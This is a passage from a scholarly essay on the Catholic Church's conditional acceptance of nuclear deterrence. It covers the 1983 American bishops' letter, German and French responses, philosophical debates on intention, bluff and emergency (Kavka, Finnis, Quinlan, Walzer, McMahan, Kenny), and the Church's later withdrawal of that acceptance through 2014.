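The bishops say that they reached their acceptance of deterrence by applying the pope's evaluation through their own "prudential judgments". Catholics could therefore reject it without rejecting Church teaching, and some did. The bishops acknowledge that some in their own ranks argued forcefully that deterrence had produced little disarmament and that conditional acceptance might help to justify a further build-up of weapons.

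Russell Shaw, the conference's secretary for public affairs, thought the bishops had focused on the wrong question. In a 1985 article he argued that rulings on particular weapons depend too much on changing facts to command the same assent as a judgement of principle. He asked instead what a person who approves of the deterrent is willing to do here and now, and thought the answer was to massacre civilians, which nobody may morally be willing to do. But whether American deterrence involves that willingness also depends on facts, including what the war plans contain and what the people who carry them out intend.

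### Orders to the crews

The Council had told soldiers to refuse criminal orders but had not said whether a soldier could serve as a missile officer. The bishops apply the rule to nuclear war, saying that "no Christian can rightfully carry out orders" deliberately aimed at killing non-combatants. In a later passage addressed to the armed forces, they remind commanders that military manuals had long forbidden harming innocent civilians. They say that refusing to commit such an act shows courage and patriotism, not cowardice or treason.

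The bishops also tell those who design weapons and battle plans to keep death and suffering to a minimum, and warn trainers not to dull recruits' feelings or teach them to hate the enemy. But they say they do not want to create problems for Catholics in the forces. They repeat the Council's praise of soldiers as guardians of their country's freedom, and do not ask anyone to resign. They also say the Church should support both defence industry workers who leave for reasons of conscience and those who stay.

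If Catholic officers had taken this advice seriously, many missile crew members would have been ready to fire at a Soviet missile base but would have disobeyed an order to destroy a Soviet city. If Clark was telling the truth, the government had no reason to fear such officers, because nobody would ever give them that order. Wharton had imagined a force of this kind in 1962.

An officer would find it hard to know when to refuse. Suppose he is ordered to fire his missile at one of the sixty targets in Moscow. The target may be a real command post, and nobody is deliberately aiming at civilians, so the bishops' sentence about criminal orders does not plainly cover it. But they also say that such an attack can be gravely disproportionate. He would have to judge the military value of the target, the number of people nearby and what other missiles were about to do, probably in a few minutes and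 without most of the information. The bishops ask who is involved in each superpower's threat, whether officials, military personnel or the citizens it is meant to protect, but they never say which of them must check that an attack is proportionate.

### Purposeful ambiguity

The bishops' judgements on use leave very few ways a government could rightly use nuclear weapons. It may not attack cities or strike first. It might be able to answer a nuclear attack with a limited strike on a remote military target, but the bishops doubt that the fighting would stay limited. They express "profound skepticism" about any use but stop short of saying that every use is wrong.

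If the bishops meant to leave that possibility open, the government can honestly intend some use of its weapons, as Langan thought a legitimate deterrent required. If they did not, it is keeping weapons that it must never use, and its officers are rehearsing an attack that would always be wrong.

Michael Quinlan, a British civil servant who spent much of his career in the Ministry of Defence, pressed this point in comments he wrote in 1984. In *The Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), he takes the bishops to condemn any nuclear attack serious enough for its prospect to deter anyone. He admits that some commentators, including some thought to have been close to the drafting, denied that the condemnation was absolute. He also reports that Hehir had written approvingly of "purposeful ambiguity" in the letter. *Waiting for Armageddon* (2020), an essay in a German journal on military ethics,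 offers a similar reading, in which the bishops' position allows "just enough ambiguity" to make deterrence credible.

By stopping just short of a complete prohibition, the bishops could argue against using nuclear weapons without weakening a deterrent they had decided to accept for the time being. They were addressing a large number of Catholics in the armed forces. If the bishops had told them that no order to fire a nuclear weapon could ever be right, an enemy might have wondered whether they would obey an order to launch.

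Quinlan objects that an ambiguous statement differs from a suspended judgement and is out of place in a pastoral letter. If bishops don't know whether a limited strike could be right, they can say so, and their readers will at least learn that the question is open. A letter written so that nobody can tell what they think gives readers no moral judgement to follow. The officer who has to decide about a strike on a lone missile base gets no help from vagueness intended for the Kremlin. And bishops who choose their words partly to keep an enemy afraid are taking part in the threat they are supposed to be judging.

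This is a strong objection to deliberate ambiguity, but the letter may not need that defence. Quinlan says the bishops admit no uncertainty on this point. Yet they call the debate about limited nuclear war "inconclusive", say that everyone in it is relying on hypothetical projections, and list the questions that would have to be answered to change their minds. This reads like real doubt about the facts. They believed that a disproportionate use would be wrong and thought that almost any use would be disproportionate, but they could not prove the second point.

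The larger inconsistency remains even if the doubt about one limited strike is honest. The philosopher David Hoekema found all the premises of the familiar argument against deterrence in the letter. *Whither Nuclear Deterrence* reports that he was tempted to read the letter as a syllogism with a "trick conclusion", an argument against deterrence that ends by approving it. He thought the only way to avoid this problem was to deny that the deterrent involves an intention to kill non-combatants, and he found this denial implausible.

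The bishops had Clark's word for the denial, and he may have been right about what American planners were aiming at. But his assurance did not resolve the problem of proportionality. The bishops hold that nobody may intend a disproportionate attack, and officials had told them that the government was prepared to carry out one nearly as deadly as the destruction of cities. It seems to follow that the bishops could accept deterrence only if the government removed such attacks from its war plan at once. Yet they do not ask for this in their specific recommendations, which deal with new missiles, test bans, short-range weapons and command systems. A reader could conclude that the existing plan was acceptable so long as negotiations continued.

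### The German and French letters

The West German bishops had issued their letter, *Out of Justice, Peace*, on 18 April. One paragraph in its 81 pages deals with the use of nuclear weapons. In it the bishops say that no military means may make war more feasible or more likely, and recognise that this is hard to reconcile with deterrence, since a threat deters only if the enemy believes it. They call a threat of mass destruction that "one must never carry out" morally intolerable, but add that people regard it as particularly effective in preventing war.

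For the American bishops, the danger of escalation was the main reason never to begin a nuclear war. The German bishops observed that the same danger also made deterrence work, because an attacker who knows that nobody can limit the war faces a risk he cannot calculate. Both could be right, but a government that accepts the German point has a reason not to make its nuclear options more limited, and limited options are the only ones the American bishops might conceivably have permitted.

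Winters, in *After Tension, Detente*, complains that the German bishops accept a credible threat to do something gravely immoral without arguing for it. They do not ask, for instance, whether stronger conventional forces would be enough if combined with nuclear weapons that nobody threatened to use. He may be reading slightly too much into the paragraph, since the bishops say only that people *regard* the threat as effective. The Council was just as careful in 1965 when it reported what many people thought about deterrence. But the German bishops were writing for a country that depended on the threat, and their readers would have had trouble telling whether the bishops were describing it or permitting it.

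The French bishops, in *Gagner la paix* ("Winning the Peace") that November, were more open about what they were defending. They called deterrence a "logic of distress". France practised what its strategists called deterrence of the strong by the weak. According to Winters, its strategic force had five submarines with sixteen single-warhead missiles each, eighteen land-based missiles and thirty-four bombers. These were too few to disarm the Soviet Union, so France relied on threatening cities. Its officials could not have said, as Clark did in his letter, that they did not target civilians as such.

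The American bishops accepted that it is wrong to intend an indiscriminate attack, and relied on their government's assurance that it did not intend one. The French bishops could not rely on such an assurance, so they questioned whether it is wrong to threaten such an attack. They admitted that France must appear resolved to fire, and said that the moral legitimacy of doing so was "more than problematic". But they thought it was "not obvious" whether this made the threat immoral. They preferred the threat to surrender, "without claiming to make a virtue of it".

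The Italian theologian Giuseppe Trentin attributed the difference to method: the Americans began with the Bible and just-war principles and worked towards policy, while the French began with the political conflict between East and West and argued in terms that did not depend on faith. This explains some of the difference in tone, but the arsenals may explain more, because a country with thousands of warheads can claim to choose its targets carefully, while one with about a hundred missiles cannot.

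Winters thought the French position could preserve either deterrence or morality, but not both. Besides raising the usual objections to sincere threats and to bluffs, he argued that if only the president and the prime minister know the threat is a bluff, the Church is telling everyone below them that they may in good conscience prepare to carry out a massacre. Even if the president had not decided what he would do, the submarine crews would still have to be ready to fire on cities, and the young officer from Brest could not reconcile that readiness with his convictions.

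## The dispute over intention, bluff and emergency, 1977 to 1989

While the bishops were drafting their letters, philosophers were trying to say exactly what was inconsistent about accepting deterrence and condemning its use. Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, a book that reprints his 1978 article and answers its critics, reduces the problem to three claims:

1. It would be wrong to retaliate if the enemy attacked.
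2. It is permissible to form the intention to retaliate, because nothing else will reliably prevent the attack.
3. If it would be wrong to do something in certain circumstances, it is wrong to form the intention to do it should those circumstances arise.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. Kavka thinks the American bishops seem to endorse all of them. He thinks this is because the popes had already accepted deterrence, Catholic tradition attaches great importance to intentions, and a large body of bishops had to agree on one text.

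Kavka gave up the last claim, the wrongful intentions principle. The Catholic philosophers John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez kept it and condemned deterrence. O'Brien and Quinlan argued that some nuclear retaliation would not be wrong, so a state could intend it with a clear conscience. Michael Walzer thought that deterrence was wrong but that the danger excused it.

### When a bad intention prevents a disaster

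Kavka's argument is about what he calls a special deterrent situation. A person or a state is in one if it reasonably and correctly believes four things:

- It probably has to intend, conditionally, to harm innocent people in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust act.
- The intention would very likely prevent that act.
- The harms at stake are very large, and a comparison of likely costs and benefits strongly favours having the intention.
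- If the act took place anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

*The Logic of Deterrence* gives an example of how defenders of deterrence compare the risks. Suppose nuclear war would be ten times as bad as Communist domination. Suppose also that disarming would make domination virtually certain, while keeping the deterrent carries a 1 per cent risk of war. If domination counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm of disarming is 1, and the expected harm of deterrence is 0.01 × 10, or 0.1. Kenny objects that this reasoning treats war like a storm or a flood, when the risk depends partly on what our own side would decide to do.

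Kavka adds the moral premise that when an enormous amount of harm is at stake, we should do whatever prevents the most of it. This holds only if people would otherwise suffer serious injustice and we run at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. In a special deterrent situation, forming the deterrent intention meets these conditions. We usually judge an intention by the act it leads to, because that is usually its only important effect. But a deterrent intention also affects what the enemy does, and if it succeeds, the act never happens. Kavka concludes that it can be right to intend what it would be wrong to do.

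He expects the condition about small risks to satisfy people who think that some acts are always wrong, but acknowledges that it will do so only if they prohibit acts and not intentions. For Walter Stein, resolving to massacre a city is already wrong, not merely a small risk of doing wrong.

Critics offered counterexamples, including one from the philosopher James Sterba about a gunman who intends to shoot you unless you hand over your money. Unlike the bank robber, the gunman forms his intention in order to prevent the circumstances in which he would shoot, and he will probably succeed, but his intention is still wrong. Kavka replied that the gunman is not preventing any injustice. If you had stolen the money from him and he needed it for an emergency operation to save his child's life, it would be much less clear that his intention was wrong.

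Another philosopher, Douglas Lackey, imagined someone who resolves to spit in the face of any member of a certain minority he meets, knowing that he will probably never meet one. Kavka changes this case too, so that the intention seems right. In his version, the person's family will massacre members of the minority if any approach him, and he can reliably keep them away only by intending to spit at them and letting this be known.

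These are good replies to Sterba and Lackey, but neither case is much like nuclear deterrence. The gunman threatens a thief, who is guilty, and the spitter threatens innocent people only with an insult. If the gunman could recover his money only by sincerely intending to shoot the thief's small daughter, many people would say that he may not do so, even to save his own child. Kavka could answer that nuclear deterrence protects millions of children. But Anscombe argued that murder is impermissible however many people it saves, and Kavka's examples do not answer that argument.

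### Becoming someone who would do it

A good person may also be unable to form the intention that Kavka thinks she should have. She knows that if deterrence failed, she would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. If she is rational and moral, she cannot now intend to ignore them.

David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to form the intention, it must also be rational to carry it out. Kavka answers him with a puzzle. Someone offers you a million dollars, payable tomorrow morning, if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you very sick for a day. You have an excellent reason to form the intention but no reason to carry it out, because you will already have the money when it is time to drink. Similarly, a state whose deterrent has failed can no longer prevent the attack by retaliating.

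If the good person really needs the intention, she has to become morally worse. Kavka suggests that she might re-educate herself until she cares more about revenge than about innocent lives. He compares three people facing this choice. The first refuses, and the disaster happens. The second succeeds in corrupting herself and prevents it. The third sincerely tries but fails because his decency is too deeply rooted. Kavka thinks we are inclined to admire the one who fails.

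A government seldom has to make itself willing to retaliate, because it can appoint people who already are, or train others to be. This makes Kavka's conclusion less attractive. There is something noble about giving up one's own virtue to save others, but a president who gives up a missile crew's virtue is not the one making the sacrifice. Ramsey had withdrawn his support for bluffing in 1973 partly for this reason.

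Kavka does not claim to know whether nuclear deterrence is a special deterrent situation. To be one, it would have to do more good than harm, be necessary for defence, and require a real intention to retaliate immorally. He thinks a state might be able to deter attack without that intention, in which case the wrongful intentions principle gives no reason to condemn its deterrent. If the intention is necessary, he would make an exception to the principle, but only where deterrence does more good than harm. A government that relies on this exception owes its citizens some evidence that its deterrent meets that condition.

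### The intention or the risk?

McMahan opposed nuclear deterrence but thought the argument from intention was a bad reason to oppose it. He asks whether the prohibition on the intention is absolute. If it is not, the benefits of peace and freedom might outweigh the evil of having the intention, and a government could keep its deterrent as the lesser evil. If it is absolute, he argues, it leads to the absurd conclusion that running a successful deterrent is as wrong as fighting a nuclear war, because no circumstances could excuse either.

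The second half of this dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a rule without exceptions can cover both trivial and terrible acts. Someone who thinks lying is always wrong can still think that perjury that hangs an innocent man is worse than a lie about a birthday present. McMahan allows that nuclear war would be worse and more evil than deterrence, but insists that the argument makes them equal in intrinsic character. An absolutist can deny this or accept it without much embarrassment. McMahan himself quotes Bryan Hehir, who says that traditional moral theology finds a formed intention to do evil as culpable as the deed.

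McMahan is more persuasive when he turns to what the argument's supporters do. An absolute prohibition would require a government to announce immediately that it will not use its weapons, and the American bishops ask for nothing like this. He points out that they would never offer a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance" of burning cities, so they evidently do not believe that deterrence is equally forbidden. This shows that anyone who accepts deterrence conditionally must treat the prohibition on the intention as less than absolute, though it does not refute the argument.

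McMahan then describes two imaginary countries. The leaders of Sinceria intend to retaliate if attacked. The leaders of Incertia have studied the argument from intention and have deliberately not decided whether to retaliate, although they know they might well fire under pressure. Their enemy senses their doubts, so Incertia is more likely to be attacked. On balance, its leaders are more likely than Sinceria's to use nuclear weapons, but the argument condemns only Sinceria. In another example, a head of state is certain he would never fire, and nobody else can release the weapons. His bluff protects millions of people and carries no risk that his country will use its weapons. But the crews believe the threat is real and intend to obey, so the argument condemns his policy too.

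McMahan concludes that the risk is what matters. He proposes that it is wrong, other things being equal, to support a policy that may lead to mass murder in one's name. This seems right, and it explains why it is not enough for Incertia's leaders to remain undecided. But risk is not all that matters, since we would think worse of a leader who wanted to burn a city than of one who was afraid that he might, even if the risk were the same.

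His version also fits conditional acceptance better than the argument from intention does. Because the objection is not absolute, a very great danger could outweigh it for a time, and a government could weaken the objection by reducing the risk. But someone has to estimate the risks of keeping the weapons and of giving them up, and the bishops' conditions do not require estimates of either.

### An emergency that does not end

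Walzer had defended deterrence in 1977, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, without denying that it is wrong. He bases his defence on what he calls a supreme emergency, arguing that a country may break the rule against killing the innocent only if it faces a danger that is both imminent and extraordinary, such as enslavement or extermination. Ordinary defeat is not enough. His example is Britain in 1940 and 1941, when it had few allies, a Nazi victory seemed close and bombers were almost its only means of attacking Germany. He thinks this may have justified bombing German cities at the time, but did not justify the bombing later in the war, when the Allies had other ways to win and most of the German victims died.

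Walzer then argues that nuclear weapons have made supreme emergency a permanent condition. Each side lives in constant danger of destruction or nuclear blackmail, and threatening the other may be the only practical protection. The threat remains immoral, so governments must look for another way to keep the peace and be willing to take some risks to find one. This is close to conditional acceptance, except that Walzer lets extreme danger override the prohibition on murder, whereas the bishops hold that nothing can.

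It is odd to call a permanent condition an emergency. In the British case, the exception stayed narrow because the emergency was limited in time, which let Walzer excuse the early raids and condemn Dresden. If the emergency lasts as long as nuclear weapons exist, a government can use it to excuse threats against cities for centuries. Walzer could correctly reply that a danger does not become less serious by lasting. But an excuse with no time limit gives the government no reason to hurry, so ending the threats depends on whether it takes seriously the duty to look for alternatives.

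The excuse also applies only to making the threat, not to carrying it out. Britain bombed in 1940 hoping to avoid defeat, but a country whose cities are already in ruins would save nobody by destroying the enemy's. So if deterrence failed completely, Walzer's conditions would give no grounds for the retaliation that made the threat frightening.

Walzer sums up his position as "we threaten evil in order not to do it". McMahan finds this absurd, since a country could ensure that it never used nuclear weapons by getting rid of them. His criticism of the sentence is fair, but it does not refute the argument from emergency, because Walzer mainly fears an enemy who has nuclear weapons when we do not.

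### Why thousands of people cannot bluff

Finnis, Boyle and Grisez gave the most thorough defence of the wrongful intentions principle in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They argued that American and British policy still threatened civilians. Whatever officials said about targeting, the policy depended on the Soviet leaders' fear of losing a large part of their population in a final retaliation.

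They also thought that deterrence is a public act of the nation, so its intention lies in what the nation proposes to do rather than in the president's private thoughts. The government proposes to respond to certain attacks with enormous destruction, and officials, officers and voters take part by adopting that proposal or helping to carry it out. A president who privately resolves never to fire does not change the proposal, just as a company that sells fraudulent shares is still committing fraud even if its chairman secretly hopes to repay everyone.

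Together with the older point that a bluffing leader still needs crews who would fire, this gives a case against the bluff in six steps:

1. A nuclear threat deters only if the enemy thinks that the state might carry it out.
2. *The premise about numbers:* to be able to carry it out, the state needs thousands of people to plan the attack, maintain the weapons, and train and stand ready to launch them.
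3. Thousands of people could not keep it secret that the threat was a bluff.
4. So most of them must believe that the threat is real and be ready to fire if ordered.
5. People who are ready to massacre on command have a conditional intention to massacre.
6. The policy therefore involves this intention, whatever the leader has privately decided, and those who knowingly support the policy share in the wrong.

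The premise about numbers was plainly true of the superpowers in the 1980s, but only because of how they organised their forces. McMahan makes Incertia small and undemocratic so that its few leaders can stay undecided without ruining their deterrent. The argument also assumes that the participants are people, since a machine, as Kavka says, has no intentions.

The fifth step is open to question because a soldier may be willing to obey without having formed any definite plan to kill. Kenny accepts that willingness is weaker than intention, and that a leader can deter by merely keeping the option open. But he argues that this makes little moral difference, because calling something absolutely wrong means that it is not an option, so nobody may keep it open. If he is right, the argument still applies to Incertia's leaders.

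Kavka rejects the wrongful intentions principle but supports the idea that a nation can intend what its leaders do not. He proposes that a group intends to do something in certain circumstances if it has the means, has plans to use them, and would probably do so. Suppose every member of a society secretly opposes retaliation and intends not to take part, but believes that all the others favour it. If an attack came, enough of them would probably give in to the pressure and fire. Kavka thinks this nation intends to retaliate, although nobody in it does.

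This plausibly describes the nation, but it is not clear whom it makes guilty. If no individual in that society intends a massacre, the wrongful intentions principle does not obviously condemn any of them, though they may be badly at fault for keeping an arrangement that will lead them into one. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez's argument requires people who knowingly take part in the public threat, and actual nuclear forces included many such people.

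Citizens' responsibility is harder to judge. McMahan says that a deterrent needs only a fairly small number of people with the intention, and that the rest of society can avoid thinking about it, as most people do. But he also sees that voters who demand a deterrent cause their leaders to form the intention, just as a bluffing leader causes his crews to form it. If that is wrong for the leader, it is wrong for the voters. Taxpayers who openly oppose the policy seem to be in a different position, since nobody could say that they have adopted the threat as their own.

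Finnis, Boyle and Grisez concluded that the West must give up its nuclear deterrent at once, even if the Soviet Union did not, and even if the result was Soviet domination. They did not claim that this would turn out for the best, because they thought the lives, freedom and justice at stake had no common measure. Calculations of the overall good could therefore neither justify deterrence nor condemn it. McMahan said the bishops should have drawn this same frightening conclusion from their own principles.

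### Possession, threat and use

Kenny tried to find out which part of deterrence is wrong by distinguishing between possessing nuclear weapons, threatening to use them, and using them. He thinks possession is mostly what frightens an enemy. The enemy does not know whether we would retaliate, and neither do we. Even an American president cannot know what his successors would do, or what he would do himself in a real crisis. McGeorge Bundy, a former American national security adviser, called this existential deterrence, because it rests on uncertainty about what could happen rather than on what governments have declared.

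If possessing nuclear weapons is enough to deter, there might be nothing wrong with possessing them. Kenny's objection is again about the crews, because a nation could not destroy cities unless they were willing to fire. Every serviceman he had spoken to profoundly hoped that the order would never come, but each was required to be willing to obey it. Kenny was not a pacifist and thought the military profession honourable, but he found it "very horrible" that a policy made willingness to commit mass murder a mark of the good serviceman.

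Kenny argues that peacetime attitudes matter because people would have no time to change them if war came, and would mostly do what they had planned and rehearsed. An American president would have about thirty minutes to identify an attack by intercontinental missiles and decide what to do. In Europe, some Soviet missiles could arrive in ten minutes, and seven command organisations working in six languages controlled the nuclear weapons.

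So he asked every defender of deterrence what we should do if it fails. Someone who answers that we would have to surrender agrees with him on the moral principle, and the two can discuss risks and costs. Someone who says that we would have to go through with it is "a man with murder in his heart". Cardinal Hume avoided the question when he defended conditional acceptance in *The Times* in November 1983. He wrote that if deterrence failed, "we shall have moved into a new situation" and those concerned would bear a heavy responsibility. Hume's answer does not help an officer, who has to know beforehand what he is promising to do.

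### A deterrent that someone could rightly use

Quinlan agreed with Finnis, Boyle and Grisez about how many people deterrence involves but drew the opposite conclusion. He knew from his years at the Ministry of Defence that a deterrent needs "many thousands" of people to design, build, train, exercise and plan. If every use of the weapons is wrong, these people must choose targets and rehearse launches for an attack they have resolved never to make. Quinlan thought they could not live with this for long, and that a democracy could not go on asking it of them. He concluded that either deterrence is wrong or some uses of nuclear weapons can be right.

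He admits that both alternatives are terrible. Renouncing the weapons leaves them to "the unscrupulous and the aggressive" for the rest of history. Defending their use means reconciling it with the rules of discrimination and proportionality. He says that, by ordinary standards, either difficulty would rule out the position that faces it. But he thinks the bishops' middle way is incoherent, so one must choose the less bad of the two, and he chooses to defend some use.

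Quinlan rules out attacks intended to destroy populations, even in reprisal. He defends limited strikes on an aggressor's forces, economy and political control, the kind Kenny doubted, and asks whether the civilian deaths would be disproportionate. He says almost everyone would accept a hundred unintended deaths to stop a tyrant from conquering the world, but almost nobody would accept a hundred million, so there must be a point in between at which the deaths become disproportionate. A state could build a force able to inflict damage just below that point in the worst case it can reasonably imagine, and that force might be large enough to deter.

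Quinlan is right that there must be such a point, but this does not show that an adequate deterrent lies below it. If the smallest strike that would stop the aggressor would kill thirty million civilians, and the limit is five million, the state has no strike that is both sufficient and permissible. Quinlan says only that it is "not obvious" that this must always be so, and puts the burden of proof on those who would condemn all such strikes. Kenny's estimate of tens of millions of dead in eastern Europe partly meets that burden.

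Quinlan also suggests that the more losses an aggressor will tolerate, the more inhuman he must be, and so the more harm we may do to stop him. This argument is ingenious but disturbing, because the people who would die in larger numbers are the cruel government's subjects, who have usually had the least say in what it does.

O'Brien reached a similar position by a different route. He complained that the bishops and the popes had judged the means of defence without seriously examining the threat. He reasonably argued that nobody can judge whether a defence is proportionate without asking what Soviet rule over western Europe would be like. He was less convincing when he suggested that a war with a very strong just cause may count as just despite serious violations, such as the Allied bombing of cities. The war against Hitler may well have been just as a whole, but that does not make the burning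 of Hamburg permissible, and a deterrent based on doing the same to another city would still be a threat to commit a crime.

O'Brien was franker than most defenders of limited nuclear war about its prospects. He thought NATO might keep a war with short-range and medium-range nuclear weapons within just-war limits, but that the odds against this were considerable. He therefore wanted much stronger conventional forces, even if the United States had to bring back the draft. This was sensible advice, but it suggests that the usable deterrent he defended had yet to be built, and that his argument did not justify the one that existed in 1983.

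Kavka also argues that if a state sincerely promises to strike only remote military targets, the enemy can move his most valuable forces into cities, as Clark had warned, and leave it with nothing worth hitting. If the state's leaders keep the policy secret to prevent this, their crews and citizens will still believe that they are supporting unrestricted retaliation. Kavka fears, too, that such a deterrent would be less robust. It might deter cautious Soviet leaders but not a reckless one, whom governments might recognise too late, as they did Hitler. If it made war more likely, it might even endanger more enemy civilians, though Kavka admits that nobody knows whether it would.

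### Flies and bees

Quinlan's position depends on double effect, since he accepts that a strategic nuclear strike would certainly kill civilians. Brian Wicker replied to him in *Double Effect* (*New Blackfriars*, 2009), building on Quinlan's example of a driver who kills flies on his windscreen. The flies' deaths are no part of driving, so they are a side effect.

Wicker adds a friend, Fred, who wants dead flies for his research and asks the driver to collect some in this way. Killing flies is now part of what the driver is doing. Suppose the law forbids killing bees, and there are always bees on this road. The driver cannot do what Fred asks without killing some of them. Wicker thinks that a driver who says he was aiming only at the flies is treating his intention as a searchlight that he can point at one insect and away from another. Similarly, a submarine commander ordered to explode a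 nuclear weapon at the Soviet naval headquarters near Murmansk cannot obey without killing the families who live there. Wicker concludes that their deaths are part of the act, and that both the commander and those who gave the order are answerable for them.

The searchlight is a good image for what Anscombe called a little speech to oneself. But Wicker condemns too much. He defines a side effect as something for which the agent is not answerable, then shows that the driver is answerable for the bees. On the traditional view we are answerable for side effects too, which is why the rule of proportionality exists. The driver has no use for the bees, just as the crew bombing the arms factory has no use for the deaths next door. By Wicker's reasoning, that crew would be murderers too.

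Wicker says that the driver could be excused if he fitted a net that let flies through and kept most of the bees out. He thinks that careful aiming would not be enough for a nuclear weapon. Something would have to prevent most of the civilian deaths, and he has never heard of such a thing. This part of his reply does not depend on his account of intention. If an attack on Murmansk would kill nearly everyone who lived there, a government calling it legitimate would have to explain what could justify so many deaths, even if it wished the residents no harm.

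### The Methodist bishops and Ramsey's answer

In 1986 the bishops of the United Methodist Church, Ramsey's denomination, went further than the Catholic bishops. In their pastoral letter *In Defense of Creation* they rejected any use of nuclear weapons and said the churches should no longer bless deterrence, even as a temporary measure. They thought the continuing arms race had destroyed whatever moral case there had been for deterrence, so in effect they had decided that the conditions for accepting it had not been met.

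However, the bishops did not ask the United States to disarm immediately and alone. They allowed nuclear states to keep their weapons for a strictly limited time while reducing them together in agreed stages, and based this on what they called an "ethic of reciprocity". In practice, this is hard to distinguish from what Cardinal Krol had tolerated in 1979. Weapons left in their silos during negotiations still deter, with or without a church's approval, and their crews must either be ready to fire them or be told not to. The bishops had changed the justification for keeping the weapons without saying which of these the crews should do.

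Ramsey answered the Methodist bishops in *Speak Up for Just War or Pacifism*, published in 1988, the year he died. His main complaint, reflected in the title, was that they had moved between the two positions under the name of "just peace" without accepting the obligations of either. He respected both positions. A pacifist can reject nuclear deterrence because he rejects all war, while a just-war thinker can reject particular threats because of what they would do to the innocent. Ramsey thought that if the bishops were pacifists, they should have said so and told Methodists in the armed forces what followed. Otherwise, they owed their readers an account of which weapons a state might justly keep and what it might justly aim them at.

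## How far the Church has withdrawn its acceptance, 1988 to 2026

In 1988 the American Catholic bishops reviewed their conditions for accepting nuclear deterrence, two years after the Methodist bishops had in effect decided that such conditions had failed. The Catholic bishops kept their 1983 acceptance, and they had some grounds for it. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to scrap their intermediate-range land-based missiles, including the Pershing II. Several experts had told the bishops that two missiles, the Pershing II and the MX, would be dangerous in a crisis, and the MX was already going into its silos.

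The bishops had asked for progress towards disarmament without saying how much, so anyone reviewing deterrence later had to decide how much was enough. Over the next thirty years many Catholic leaders concluded that there had been too little. Some also began to argue that deterrence could never have led to disarmament, or that it was wrong whatever it led to. Accepting either argument would change the Church's teaching, whereas a finding of too little progress only applies the existing teaching.

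### A stricter test

Nebel and Reichberg (2015), in *Nuclear Deterrence*, reprint part of *The Harvest of Justice Is Sown in Peace*, which the American bishops issued in November 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The bishops reported two opinions about their conditional acceptance of deterrence. Some people thought it was still justified, because governments had cut many of the most destabilising weapons and needed some of the rest to deter existing nuclear threats. Others thought the bishops should withdraw it, since the Soviet threat had gone and the nuclear powers still seemed unwilling to give up their weapons. This second group also asked how the United States could tell other countries to do without nuclear weapons while calling its own morally necessary.

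The conference kept its conditional acceptance but made the conditions harder to meet. In 1983 the bishops had accepted deterrence as a way to prevent "other actions" that might lead directly to a nuclear exchange. Now they wanted the government to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and to reject any proposal to deter non-nuclear threats with them. They also said that eliminating the weapons "should be a policy goal" as well as a moral ideal, so dismantling two-thirds of the arsenal while planning to keep the rest permanently would not have met their conditions.

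In June 1998, seventy-five bishops decided that the United States had failed it. They were all members of Pax Christi, a Catholic peace movement, and the signatures on Pax Christi USA's *The Morality of Nuclear Deterrence* (1998) include those of Raymond Hunthausen and Leroy Matthiesen, who had opposed the deterrent in the early 1980s. They made three findings:

1. Deterrence was no longer an interim policy. The government planned to spend about $60 billion over twelve years on maintaining, designing and testing weapons, on a timetable that ran to 2065.
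2. Its purpose had grown. According to press reports of a presidential directive, American nuclear weapons were now also meant to deter chemical and biological attacks, countries without nuclear weapons, and threats to other vital interests.
3. It was not leading to disarmament. The United States had got rid of some "superfluous" weapons but had no intention of giving up the rest.

The bishops concluded that the moral legitimacy they had reluctantly granted was "now lacking", and that deterrence as a national policy deserved condemnation.

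Their second finding is the strongest, because the government had openly adopted purposes that the conference had ruled out in 1993. The spending is harder to judge. Its defenders said that a ban on nuclear tests, which the bishops had wanted since 1983, required it, because laboratories that could no longer explode weapons needed another way to check that they worked. But the Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999, and the spending continued.

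The declaration represented only its signatories, and the conference as a whole did not withdraw its acceptance. In 2000 the German bishops wrote that the old assessment, that deterrence was tolerable only as a temporary response, had "lost none of its validity", but they did not say whether that temporary period had ended. The American signatories wrote that they spoke out of love for the people who would have to launch the weapons as well as for the victims, but like the conference in 1983, they did not tell missile crews to resign.

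### From a step to an obstacle

The Holy See, the Church's central government, changed its judgement gradually, in a series of texts that Nebel and Giudetti trace. The Catechism of 1992 repeated the Council's remark that many people think deterrence keeps the peace, but added that deterrence gives rise to "strong moral reservations". Archbishop Renato Martino, the Holy See's observer at the United Nations, said in 1997 that nuclear weapons "cannot be justified" and in 2001 that deterrence "prevents genuine nuclear disarmament".

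Martino's claim is too strong. It implies that no government could ever have met John Paul II's condition that deterrence be a step towards disarmament, however sincerely it tried. But the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now, and the United States and Russia made nearly all of these cuts while relying on deterrence. More plausibly, a government that believes nuclear weapons keep it safe can give up the ones it does not need, but has a standing reason to keep the last few hundred.

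In his 2006 World Day of Peace message, Benedict XVI called it "completely fallacious" to rely on nuclear arms for security, because a nuclear war would have no victors, "only victims". A defender of deterrence could agree that nobody would win, since he expects the threat to work for that reason. Benedict criticised the policy as a mistake but did not discuss whether the threat involves a wrongful intention. He asked for "progressive and concerted" disarmament, much as his predecessor had.

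The Holy See's diplomats meanwhile explained how this fitted with the message of 1982. Archbishop Celestino Migliore told a conference in 2005 that the Holy See had given deterrence only a "limited acceptance" during the Cold War, on condition that it led to disarmament, and had never approved it as a permanent measure. In 2013 Archbishop Dominique Mamberti said that the time for accepting deterrence was "long passed".

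### Two arguments in one paper

In December 2014 the Holy See sent a paper to a conference in Vienna on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Disarmament: Time for Abolition* recalls that the Church had provisionally accepted possession on the condition that it was a step towards disarmament, and says that this condition has not been met, "far from it". As a result, the nuclear establishment "has lost much of its legitimacy", according to the paper. The seventy-five bishops had made this argument about the United States, and the Holy See extended it to every nuclear power.

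But the paper also questions the distinction between possessing nuclear weapons and using them, on which the earlier acceptance rested. It says that talk of intention hides how a deterrent works. Even before an enemy attacks, an arsenal requires targeting plans, training drills, readiness checks, alerts and "screening for conscientious objectors among operators", all of which prepare for use. The paper concedes that "a narrow casuistry" might show that possession is not evil in itself, but says that it comes very close, because the weapons deter only by threatening masses of people with death.

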